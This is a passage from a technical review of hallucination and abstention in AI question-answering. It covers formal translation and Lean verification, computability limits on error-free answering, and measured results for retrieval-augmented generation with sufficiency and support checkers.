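| Amazon's service, one translation | 344 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Language model judging directly, no solver | 435 | 35 | 8.0% | 35.4% |
| Logic-LM | 243 | 33 | 13.6% | 18.6% |
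| LINC | 76 | 1 | 1.3% | 6.6% |

LINC wrongly approved only one answer, but it failed to produce a verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases. Amazon's service with one translation did no better than a language model that read the policy and judged the answer directly. The solver's reasoning was valid in every case, so the errors must have come from the rules or the translations.

The model wrote the rules in this test, and no one corrected them. When people spent several hours correcting the rules for Ryanair's refund policy, wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25 to 45.5 percent. These results are encouraging, but the service approved only 20 answers in that test. Even if those answers were a random sample, zero errors in 20 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 14 percent. About two-thirds of the test cases had also been available during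 the corrections.

### Comparing what translations mean

Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals in Amazon's test, but also 148 of the 317 right ones. Agreement helps most when translators make different mistakes, and some mistakes are natural enough for all of them to make. Suppose a nurse asks, "Did all of Ivan's penicillin tests come back negative?" The literal translation is

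∀*t* (test(*t*, Ivan) → negative(*t*))

In logic, this is true if Ivan has never had a test. Three models could easily write the same formula, and if the table of tests is complete and has no entry for Ivan, the program will answer "Yes".

Disagreement between translations is more informative. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses a solver to compare translations of the same requirement, and treats persistent disagreement as a sign that the wording has more than one plausible reading. The user can then clarify the wording. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) also compares several translations by meaning and uses the differences to guide the models towards a single formula. NeuroSTAR reached 96.4 and 100 percent accuracy on two strict test sets. The researchers had removed 48 percent of the original benchmark data as ambiguous or inconsistent, so these rates may not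 carry over to requirements as people write them.

When translations differ, the most common one may be the wrong choice. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, tested 20 security requirements for Amazon's cloud. Majority vote chose an unsafe formula, one that would let a violation through, in a quarter of the cases. In their method, a solver orders the candidate formulas from strict to loose. For "all requests to the payment service must be authenticated", a strict candidate requires both a certificate and a signed token, while a loose one accepts any valid credential. The method starts with a strict formula that meets the requirement and moves to a looser one only if a language model confirms that the additional cases it allows would also meet the requirement.

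Acar and Goldweber proved that the method is safe if the model never wrongly answers "yes". A mistaken "no" only makes the rule stricter than necessary. The method chose no unsafe formula in the 20 cases, but they found at least three among 152 further requirements. Safety depends on the model correctly judging the small difference between two formulas rather than a whole translation, which seems easier, but the model can still make mistakes.

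### Translating back for review

A program can also translate the formal query back into ordinary language for the user to confirm. For the orchestra question, it might display, "This will calculate the average number of people who attended each show." Anyone who wanted the capacity would notice the difference. The wording has to come from the query alone, because a model that is also given the question may repeat the question's wording. Amazon's service displays its rules using fixed "if ... then ..." templates, which prevents a language model from adding errors.

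In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) tested this kind of review on access policies, the rules that control who can use a cloud system. Their tool has a language model describe the requests that a policy allows, measures how closely the description matches the policy, and uses an exact formal description instead if the match is too poor. On the hardest task in their user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy from 39 to 93 percent.

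The final answer needs the same care because a model can misstate a correct result. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) requires the formal result to support every factual claim in the model's explanation. The explanation may omit details, but any unsupported claim counts as a hallucination.

### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics has the strongest guarantee for the middle step. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom that translates a problem from words into Lean and writes a proof. A separate checker then verifies every step. Once Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, barring a bug in Lean itself, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the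 mathematician meant.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A Lean version might read

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

The statement compiles but is false, because ℕ includes zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement.

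Translation errors that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". This means that there is a point *x* where the function's value is at least as high as at every point *y*. If the translation swaps "there is" and "every", the statement becomes "for every *y* there is an *x* where the value is at least as high", which is trivially true because *x* can be *y* itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader might believe that Lean had verified the original theorem.

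A Lean file may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result. Its disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shapes of spaces, came with a Lean proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the accompanying papers describe infinitely many.

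Reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. Axiom's system proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When the Xena post appeared, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often translations into Lean go wrong. With all its tools, their GPT-5.2 system produced translations that compiled for 198 of 227 statements. Automatic judges rejected 67 of these translations, and human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 were wrong, which is 27 percent of those that compiled. One original statement was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the translated statement is false: the set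 containing only the zero matrix meets its conditions but does not contain the identity.

Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra produced compiling translations for 94 percent of the statements, and Claude Opus 5.5 for 96 percent. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rejected 54 of these translations, but a closer review by two other AI systems found only 4 real errors, 1 from GPT-6 Astra and 3 from Opus 5.5. The error rates among compiling translations are therefore at least about 0.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 1.4 percent for Opus 5.5. They could be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted.

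### Adding up the errors

A flawless reasoner can still give a wrong answer if the query, the facts or the final wording is faulty. Suppose the model mistranslates 3 percent of questions, false facts enter the derivation for 1 percent, and the last step misreports the result for 0.5 percent. Call these faults *T*, *F* and *R*. Since every wrong answer involves at least one of them,

Pr(wrong answer) ≤ Pr(*T* or *F* or *R*) ≤ Pr(*T*) + Pr(*F*) + Pr(*R*) = 4.5%

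The sum is an upper bound because a fault does not always produce a wrong answer. If every show had sold out, the orchestra query would have returned the right number by luck. A mistranslated query may also lead nowhere, in which case the program abstains. The sum also counts a question twice if it suffers two faults. This makes little difference when faults are rare. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

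1 − 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.995 ≈ 4.45%

The bound holds even if the errors aren't independent, which matters because a confusing question may cause both a bad translation and a badly worded reply. Translation accounts for two-thirds of the total here, so even a perfect database would lower the bound only to 3.5 percent.

The 1 percent allowed for false facts is a share of questions. If each answer relies on several database entries, the share of false entries usually has to be below 1 percent, because each entry adds its own chance of error.

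All these rates are also shares of the questions asked. If the system abstains on 60 percent of questions and all the faulty cases are among the 40 percent it answers, a bound of 4.5 percent of all questions allows a selective risk of up to 4.5/40, or about 11 percent. To bound selective risk at 4.5 percent, the designer has to measure all three fault rates on only the answered questions.

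## Limits on what an error-free system can answer

Even if every translation, stored fact and final wording were perfect, no program could correctly answer every question of certain yes-or-no kinds, however much time and memory it had. If it must always answer, some of its answers will be false, which is what "fabricated" means in this section. Abstaining allows it to avoid these errors, but only by leaving some questions unanswered that have a definite answer.

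### Forced answers

The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program eventually stops on a given input or runs forever. Running the program can confirm that it stops, but a program that is still running after a year may stop later.

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program answers every question of this kind correctly. Suppose an engineer has a program H that always replies "Yes" (it stops) or "No" (it runs forever). She can use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and does the following:

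1. It asks H whether that program stops when given its own text as input.
2. If H replies "Yes", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H replies "No", D stops.

Suppose an engineer has a system H that answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a given program will stop on a given input. She writes a program D that takes a program's text, asks H whether that program stops when run on its own text, and then does the opposite of what H predicts. She then runs D on its own text. If H answers "Yes", D loops forever, and if H answers "No", D stops, so H is wrong either way. The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so it applies to a neural network as much as to a logic program. H must also be wrong infinitely often. If it made only finitely many mistakes, the engineer could store the corrections in a table and would then have a perfect program, which is impossible.

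This argument fails if H can abstain. Suppose D also stops when H replies "I don't know". H can avoid an error by abstaining, but D then stops, so the right answer was "Yes".

### How much an abstaining program can cover

Imamura treats the forced-answer case as background and asks what limit remains once a program may abstain. Take two sets of questions with no members in common: *A*, where the program should answer "Yes", and *B*, where it should answer "No". On all other questions it may abstain. A set *S* separates *A* from *B* if it contains all of *A* and none of *B*:

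*A* ⊆ *S* ⊆ ℕ \ *B*

Here ℕ stands for all the questions, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and \ *B* means "leaving out *B*".

Suppose a program answers "Yes" to every question in *A* and "No" to every question in *B*. Then the set *S* of all questions to which it answers "Yes" contains all of *A* and nothing from *B*, so *S* separates *A* from *B*.

If the program always replies, *S* is also computable, meaning that a program can determine whether any given question belongs to it. It only has to run the system and see whether the reply is "Yes". However, some pairs of sets have no computable separating set, and mathematicians call these pairs computably inseparable. For example, let *A* be the programs that print 0 when given their own text, and *B* the programs that print 1. If a computable set *S* separated them, someone could write a program P that prints 1 when given a text in *S* and 0 when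 given any other text. Now give P its own text:

- If P is in *S*, it prints 1, so it belongs to *B*, and *S* contains nothing from *B*.
- If P is not in *S*, it prints 0, so it belongs to *A*, and *S* contains all of *A*.

Both cases are contradictory, so no such *S* exists. Therefore, no computable system can be free of errors and also answer every member of a computably inseparable pair, even if it is allowed to abstain on everything outside the pair. This is surprising, because each question in the pair is easy to settle by running the program and reading what it prints. But the system can't always determine in advance whether a program will print anything.

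The same limit applies in mathematics to the usual axioms for whole numbers with addition and multiplication, assuming they are consistent. Some sentences are provable from the axioms, some are refutable (their negation is provable), and some are neither. An ideal assistant would answer "Yes" to the provable ones, "No" to the refutable ones and "I don't know" to the rest. Nobody can build such an assistant, because the provable and refutable sentences are computably inseparable. Any assistant that always replies and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some provable or refutable sentences, and the table argument shows that there are infinitely many of them.

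### Where the limit does not apply

Imamura's worst-case theorem shows that some questions in a family must go unanswered. It does not show how many of those questions people ask, or what error rate any real system has.

This limit also does not apply where a program can settle every question. A program that looks up answers in a finite table can do so because every lookup ends. The hospital program with its drug allergies can too, because its facts and rules mention only finitely many patients and drugs, so it can derive every consequence and then stop. But finding the certain answers on the open-world reading is undecidable in general, so a program that always finishes and returns only certain answers must miss some of them.

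Even some parts of mathematics are not subject to this limit. Presburger arithmetic covers statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication, such as "every number is either even or odd". A known procedure can determine whether any such statement is true. As Imamura points out, the existence of this procedure does not show whether a deployed language model will get the answers right.

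### Time limits

A program that need not always reply can do better on ordinary arithmetic. It generates every proof in turn, answering "Yes" if it finds a proof of the sentence and "No" if it finds a refutation. It therefore answers every provable or refutable sentence without error. On the remaining sentences it runs forever, and a user who is still waiting can't tell whether an answer will come. However, Imamura proves that for certain harder pairs of sets, even a program that may run forever cannot cover both without error.

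A time limit turns endless searches into abstentions, but it also cuts off some searches that would have succeeded. No formula for the limit avoids this. If a designer could calculate, from each sentence, a limit long enough to find any proof or refutation that exists, the search would settle every sentence that can be proved or refuted and abstain on the rest, which no system can do.

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) found the same need to give up in a simple medical calculation. A patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments that deliver *a*₁ and *a*₂ per second, in the shortest total time. With rates of 1/10 and 1/2, the answer is two seconds of the second treatment. In general, using only the faster treatment takes the least time, and if the rates are equal, any split takes the same time.

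The calculation becomes difficult if the question can describe each rate by a program that prints closer and closer approximations to it. If the two rates are equal, the approximations never separate, and no finite amount of checking can confirm that they never will. A system that must answer has to stop checking at some point. Someone with access to its code can then write a question in which the approximations separate only after that point, in whichever direction makes the answer wrong.

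Bastounis and colleagues prove that a system can avoid these errors if the user sets a time limit in minutes. The system gives an answer with a proof if it finds one in that time, and otherwise says "I don't know". Given enough time, it will answer any question that has a single solution. No system without an adjustable time limit can answer all of these questions and abstain on the rest. The questions they construct to make always-answering systems fail are slightly longer than the system's own code, which would mean gigabytes of text for a large language model, though they add that shorter ones exist.

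Time limits also cause abstentions on questions that are decidable but slow to answer. For Presburger arithmetic, the worst-case time for a statement of length *n* is at least about 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps, for some constant *c* > 0. Adding 1/*c* symbols to the statement squares this bound, so a million steps become a trillion. Kalai and colleagues give decryption as an example of a hard question where "I don't know" is a valid answer. A program could in principle try every key, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and testing a trillion per second would take around 10¹⁹ years. For a user, this abstention is no different from one on an undecidable question.

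### The dispute over inevitability

The best-known claim that errors are unavoidable comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They assume that every question has exactly one correct output, given by a function *f*, and count any other output as a hallucination. Their proof lists all the language models of some kind, at every stage of their training, and numbers the possible questions. It then chooses *f* so that the correct output for question 1 differs from what model 1 produces, the correct output for question 2 differs from what model 2 produces, and so on. With three models and one-word answers, it might go like this:

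| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **red** | blue | red |
| Model 2 | blue | **I don't know** | red |
| Model 3 | red | red | **blue** |
| Correct output | blue | red | red |

Each model is wrong on the question in bold. If the construction instead makes the correct output for each question differ from the outputs of all the models listed so far, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. More training data cannot help, because the list already includes the model at every later stage of training.

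Kalai and colleagues reply that models can abstain, as their example system built from a database and a calculator does. If abstaining isn't an error, model 2 in the table makes no mistake on question 2.

Xu and colleagues consider abstention, but argue that a useful model must eventually answer something outside its training data, and that their construction can then make that answer wrong. The construction can do this only because they are free to choose the facts after the model answers. If a calculator answers "11" to 3 + 8, some other function gives a different output for those inputs, but that function is not addition. They also say their theorem does not cover models with access to databases or other tools, since these supply information about *f* beyond the training examples.

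The results are therefore compatible, because they rest on different assumptions:

| | Is "I don't know" an error? | What fixes the correct answers? | What must the system answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Any computable function, chosen to defeat the models | Everything | Every model makes errors |
| Kalai and colleagues | No | Stored facts and arithmetic | Only a fixed list and well-formed sums | An error-free system exists |
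| Imamura | No | A fixed definition | Both sides of an inseparable pair | No error-free system exists |

Imamura's version is the relevant one for a system that may abstain. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that hallucination cannot be eliminated in the real world does not follow if abstaining is not an error and the facts stay fixed.

Another reply accepts their definition and asks how often the errors occur. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose question number *i* comes up with probability 1/2^*i*. A system that is wrong on every question from number 21 onwards makes infinitely many errors, but a user encounters one only about once in a million questions.

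Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training examples, drawn from the same source as the later questions, can make the probability of error as close to zero as one likes. The method in their proof memorises the examples and returns a blank for anything new. If the blank counts as an abstention, this system makes no errors. The method needs an impractical amount of data. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and the bound on the number of examples is even larger. Suzuki and colleagues use the method only to show that computability theory cannot explain the errors people see in practice, and their argument on that point seems right.

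The claim that hallucination is inevitable still circulates. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) lists Xu and colleagues' result as part of a "theoretical ceiling" on text generators that produce one word at a time. But the proof does not rely on word-by-word generation.

### Detecting errors automatically

If a system can't avoid all errors by itself, a separate program might catch them. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that judges a whole model. The detector has a list of candidates for the set of all true statements. It receives true statements one at a time, and can check whether the model would output any statement. After each true statement it receives, it gives a verdict on whether the model ever outputs a falsehood. It succeeds if its verdict is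 always right from some point on.

They prove that this is possible exactly when a program could eventually identify the right candidate from the same stream of true statements. For most collections of candidates, no program can.

Suppose a model asserts every statement on an endless numbered list, and either all of them are true or exactly one is false. Someone shows the detector true statements from the list but holds back number 1. The detector must eventually conclude that the model hallucinates, since number 1 may be the false one. The person then supplies number 1 and holds back another statement that has not yet appeared. If this continues forever, every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true, yet the detector has concluded infinitely many times that the model hallucinates.

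Giving the detector statements labelled false solves this problem, because it can then flag the model only when it receives a false statement that the model would output. If the model would output any falsehood, that statement will eventually arrive. Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training with human feedback. However, the proof assumes that every label is correct and that every statement eventually gets one. It also sets no bound on how long detection takes, so a favourable verdict means only that the detector hasn't found a falsehood yet.

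Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for the problems they study, checking an individual answer from a system that always answers is strictly harder than solving the problem, even if the checker already has a correct solution. One reason is that a problem can have many solutions. Asked to name a prime number, a system might answer 11, and a checker given only 7 as a correct answer can't tell whether 11 is also correct by comparing the two.

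Randomness doesn't help the checker either. If a randomised checker had a better than even chance of being right on every question, a program could work through its possible coin tosses until those leading to one verdict made up more than half of the total probability. That verdict would always be correct, and the theorem rules out a checker that is always right.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AI system cannot be "almost sure" of its answers, but this holds only for a guarantee that covers every possible question. A checker could still be right about 95 percent of the answers to the questions people usually ask. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) uses their theorem to motivate abstention, but does not apply it directly to language models or claim that a confidence threshold computes the kind of "I don't know" that the theorem requires.

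## Answers drawn from retrieved documents

Most organizations keep their knowledge in ordinary documents. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can answer questions from these documents without anyone first turning them into facts and rules. No soundness theorem covers RAG, because a language model writes the answer and may misread the documents or add claims that aren't in them.

Suppose a patient asks a hospital's assistant how many hours before a knee operation she must stop eating. The program goes through five steps:

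1. It searches the hospital's documents for passages that resemble the question.
2. It discards passages whose relevance score is below a cut-off.
3. A language model drafts an answer from the remaining passages, such as "Six hours".
4. A checker compares the draft with the passages.
5. If the passages support the draft, the program displays it with a citation. Otherwise it replies "I don't know".

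The check in step 4 looks for unsupported answers, whereas many of the experiments on these systems count false ones.

### Search and the relevance cut-off

Many search programs turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called vectors, and measure how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

relevance(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

Texts about similar things get similar vectors, so a high score means that a passage is about the right subject, but the passage may not contain the answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, use the question of which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the 404 "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage explaining that a 404 error can result from a mistyped address is highly relevant, but it mentions no laboratory.

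Raising the cut-off would not reliably remove that passage, since one that does name the laboratory might use different wording and score lower. The score also doesn't measure truth, so changing "CERN" to "Bell Labs" in a good passage would hardly affect it. Calibrating the cut-off statistically doesn't change what the score measures.

The search can also miss the right passage. *MuninAI* (2026) compared three language models with and without five retrieved abstracts, and all three did worse with them, by 18 to 31 percentage points. One of the models, Qwen3.6, abstained on 23 percent of questions without the abstracts and on 75 percent with them. When the relevant document was not among the five, it treated the information as unavailable. Retrieving more text makes a miss less likely, but Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, point out that longer contexts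 bring in more irrelevant material, which makes the answers worse.

### Relevant but insufficient passages

Checking whether passages contain enough information to answer the question is a better test than checking whether they are relevant. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call passages sufficient if some answer is plausible given the information in them. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. It would be sufficient if the passage also mentioned that he took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

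A program can test whether retrieved passages are sufficient to answer a question without first drafting an answer, whereas a support check requires a draft answer. Passages that contradict each other without settling the matter count as insufficient. A false passage can count as sufficient, because the test checks only whether the text yields an answer.

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult combinations of question and passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as an automatic judge, agreed with 93 percent of the labels, which means about 8 mistakes. They then had several models answer the same questions. The selective risks here come from their published percentages:

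| Model | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: selective risk | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 4% | 54% | 37% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 13% | 62% | 15% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 15% | 50% | 40% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17% | 18% | 73% | 19% | 71% |
| Gemma 27B | 25% | 26% | 56% | 35% | 78% |

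When the retrieved passages were insufficient, all five models abstained at least half the time. When they did answer, four of them were wrong more than 70 percent of the time. The models date from 2024, and only 52 of the 115 cases had insufficient passages, so each case counts for about two percentage points. Even so, for most of the models, the gap between cases with sufficient and insufficient passages is far too large to be noise.

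Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma's wrong answers rose from 10.2 percent with no context to 66.1 percent with insufficient context. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers all the questions and the second only those with insufficient passages, which are probably harder. Joren and colleagues compare another small model, Mistral 7B, on the same questions with and without retrieval. Its wrong answers fell with retrieval, from 63.6 to 59.4 percent on one dataset and from 60.4 to 44.2 percent on another.

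Abstaining whenever the retrieved passages are insufficient loses some correct answers. On larger datasets, the leading models answered 35 to 62 percent of such questions correctly, mostly from memory and sometimes by guessing between two options. Joren and colleagues therefore combine the judgment of whether the passages are sufficient with the model's confidence score, which raised accuracy on the answered questions by up to 10 percentage points in some settings. This is a sensible choice for a designer who wants true answers, but one who wants answers supported by the passages should abstain whenever they are insufficient and accept the loss of some correct answers.

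Google has since built the sufficiency check into a product that searches again when the retrieved documents are judged insufficient. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a doctor asking about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions after knee surgery. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the program searches again for "rashes". The system correctly answered 90.1 percent of 824 questions that often needed several searches. The other 9.9 percent could be wrong answers or abstentions. If the second search also found nothing, the reply "no allergic reactions" would be a fabricated negative, as in the example of the closed-world patient record, unless the notes were complete.

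### Conflicting and false sources

If one hospital leaflet gives a figure of six hours and another gives eight, consistent query answering would make a database abstain, but a language model often picks one. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave GPT-4o-mini ten handmade questions, each with two contradictory sources, and it chose one source's answer every time. When instructed to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, it abstained on all ten. Ten questions are weak evidence, but *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites a separate benchmark on which models also answered too readily when the evidence conflicted.

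A single false source is harder to deal with, whether it contains a typo or an attacker planted it. An answer copied from it passes the support check, as with the outdated profile of Angela Merkel. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests small models on this case by replacing a passage that contains the right answer with a plausible false one. Abstention is then the only response that counts as correct. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, telling such models to abstain works well when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading.

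The instruction seems unlikely to work, because nothing in the altered passage reveals the change. The model could detect the change only if another passage, or something it learned in training, contradicted the false answer.

### Answers from memory

What a model learned in training can also replace the retrieved text. To measure how often this happens, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, released a software library that builds a test from any collection of documents. It works in four steps:

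1. A language model breaks the documents into single facts and writes a question and answer for each.
2. The library removes questions that overlap, so that each answer depends on one fact only.
3. For each question, it removes the matching entry and lets the model see only other entries.
4. A second model judges whether the reply is an abstention and, if not, how accurate it is.

Since the necessary entry is always missing, the system should always abstain. Foo and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on 331 questions about Singapore government policy, covering immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. The counts below follow from their percentages:

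| Instruction and text supplied | Abstained | Fully or partly right | Mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite sources and report when there are none; no text | 6 | 78 | 247 |
| Same instruction; five similar entries | 133 | 59 | 139 |
| Use only the supplied text, otherwise abstain; all other entries | 163 | 42 | 126 |
| Same strict instruction; five similar entries | 201 | 43 | 87 |

The strict instruction helped, but even in the best setting more than a quarter of the questions got a mostly wrong answer. The 43 answers that were at least partly right were also unsupported. In a sample question from the library's documentation, for example, the model correctly named Apollo 17 as the longest Apollo mission even though the entry on it had been removed. Foo and colleagues count such answers as failures to abstain. This seems right for a government chatbot, because most of the answers it gave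 from memory were wrong and a user couldn't tell which.

A Gemini model with web search but without access to the official answers approved 59 percent of the mostly wrong answers it was tested on.

### Whether models with retrieval decline at the right time

An assistant that declines too often is also failing, and bad passages can cause this as well. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, first asked models short factual questions repeatedly without any documents, to find out which ones they could usually answer. They then asked again with different mixtures of helpful and unhelpful passages. The unhelpful passages resembled the question in wording or meaning, as real search results do. On the questions that Qwen-2.5-7B could usually answer alone, the results were:

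| Passages supplied | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Ten unhelpful | 14% | 50% | 36% |
| One helpful, nine unhelpful | 99% | 1% | 0% |

A single helpful passage was enough, even among nine distractors. Without one, the model abstained on over a third of the questions it could usually answer and got half of them wrong, so the extra abstentions did not protect against wrong answers.

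Zhou and colleagues reduced false abstentions by comparing the model's uncertainty with and without the retrieved passages. If the model is confident without the passages and they only make it less confident, the method keeps the answer it gave without them. When all the passages were unhelpful, this lowered the untrained model's false abstentions from 77 percent with a simple uncertainty cut-off to 28 percent. Its overall accuracy rose only from 44 to 52 percent.

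Those questions all had answers. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,188 questions. Half of them have no answer, or none without more information. Examples are "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?", "How many eggs do tigers lay?" and "What is the capital of Georgia?", where Georgia could mean the country or the US state. They count the reply that tigers don't lay eggs as an abstention, although it is a definite claim. Nine models answered the questions with and without a search tool that covered Wikipedia.

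On average, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent and lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. Most of the drop in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8 to 27.5 percent. The other eight fell from about 52.7 to 50.2 percent on average, and one of them improved slightly. Search therefore did little harm to abstention in most of these models. The larger problem is that they answered about half of the unanswerable questions with or without search.

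Xie and colleagues suggest that searching does not help because documents mostly record what people know and rarely state that nobody knows something. Only 13 to 22 percent of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. When all the retrieved documents did so, six models abstained 89 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 16 to 20 percent when all of them seemed to support an answer. Part of this gap may reflect easier questions, since the documents were not randomly assigned.

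Two remedies tested the explanation. Adding documents to the collection stating that a question has no answer raised correct abstention only from 50.2 to 53.8 percent, perhaps because the search ranked these documents low. Showing the models examples of good abstentions raised correct abstention to 63.4 percent, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4 to 69.6 percent.

### Checking support and citing sources

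A support checker usually splits the draft into separate claims and compares each one with the passages. The comparison may use a language model as a judge, a smaller model trained to tell whether one text follows from another, or plain text matching. All of these methods sometimes let an unsupported answer through (a miss) and sometimes block a good one (a false alarm).

Let *N* be the number of drafts, *u* the share that are unsupported, *m* the miss rate among unsupported drafts, and *f* the false-alarm rate among supported ones. Then

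unsupported answers that pass = *N* · *u* · *m*

good answers lost = *N* · (1 − *u*) · *f*

The first two columns below assume a hypothetical checker that misses 5 percent of unsupported drafts and wrongly flags 8 percent of good ones. The third column uses results from *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026). The checker in that paper searches the source for the draft's details, using exact and approximate text matching, and tests whether figures add up.

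| | Invented checker, good search | Invented checker, poor search | Text-matching checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,700 |
| Unsupported drafts | 1,000 | 4,000 | about 942 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 5% | 16% |
| False-alarm rate | 8% | 8% | 64% |
| Unsupported answers that pass | 50 | 200 | about 149 |
| Good answers lost | 720 | 480 | about 1,118 |
| Answers shown | 8,330 | 5,720 | about 788 |
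| Unsupported share of answers shown | 0.6% | 3.5% | 19% |

The hypothetical checker is equally good in both columns, but bad answers make up almost six times as large a share of what users see when the search is poor. Users therefore can't tell from a vendor's "95 percent detection rate" how far to trust an answer that passed the check.

The third column shows actual measurements from a public collection of model outputs in which people had marked the unsupported parts. The checker reduced the unsupported share from 35 to 19 percent but blocked almost two-thirds of the good outputs. It worked best on text written from structured records. On question answering, only about one in five of its alarms was correct.

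Given one output with unsupported content and one without, the language models Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini each ranked the unsupported one as riskier about 85 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for text matching. However, a model used as a judge can have the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the draft, and it will miss a false inference that both are prone to make.

Users can check an answer against the document it cites. But if the language model writes the citation itself, it can invent a document or cite a real one that does not support the claim. Răduță and colleagues point to a Stanford evaluation in which legal research tools, including some that vendors had marketed as free of hallucinations, fabricated citations and misstated what courts had decided. A program can rule out invented documents by accepting only the identifiers of passages it retrieved. The checker,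 which can make mistakes, or the reader must still judge whether the cited passage supports the claim.

### Removing the model's memory

Some researchers try to give the model less to recall. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places and organizations in the training text with labels such as PERSON184. The model can then learn how sentences work without learning facts about particular people. When someone asks a question, a program replaces the names in the question and passages with labels, then restores them in the answer.

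One model with 1.7 billion parameters could recall very little from memory. It scored 3.7 percent on a test of factual knowledge without passages, while an otherwise identical model trained on ordinary text scored 33.8 percent. But the first model did better on a comprehension test that supplied the passage, scoring 56.7 percent against 49.8 percent.

When the models could use a search tool, removing most of the recall cut the rate of unsupported answers by only about 40 percent, from 21.5 to 13.2 percent on one set of questions and from 18.7 to 11.4 percent on another. Misread passages are probably the larger cause of the rest, but some may come from facts that leaked through, since the program that finds names misses 10 to 13 percent of them and a description like "the 44th President" identifies a person without a name.

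These models are tiny by current standards, and nobody knows whether the method would work in a large one. The method also has a drawback, because a model with no memory of the facts has nothing to compare a false passage with.

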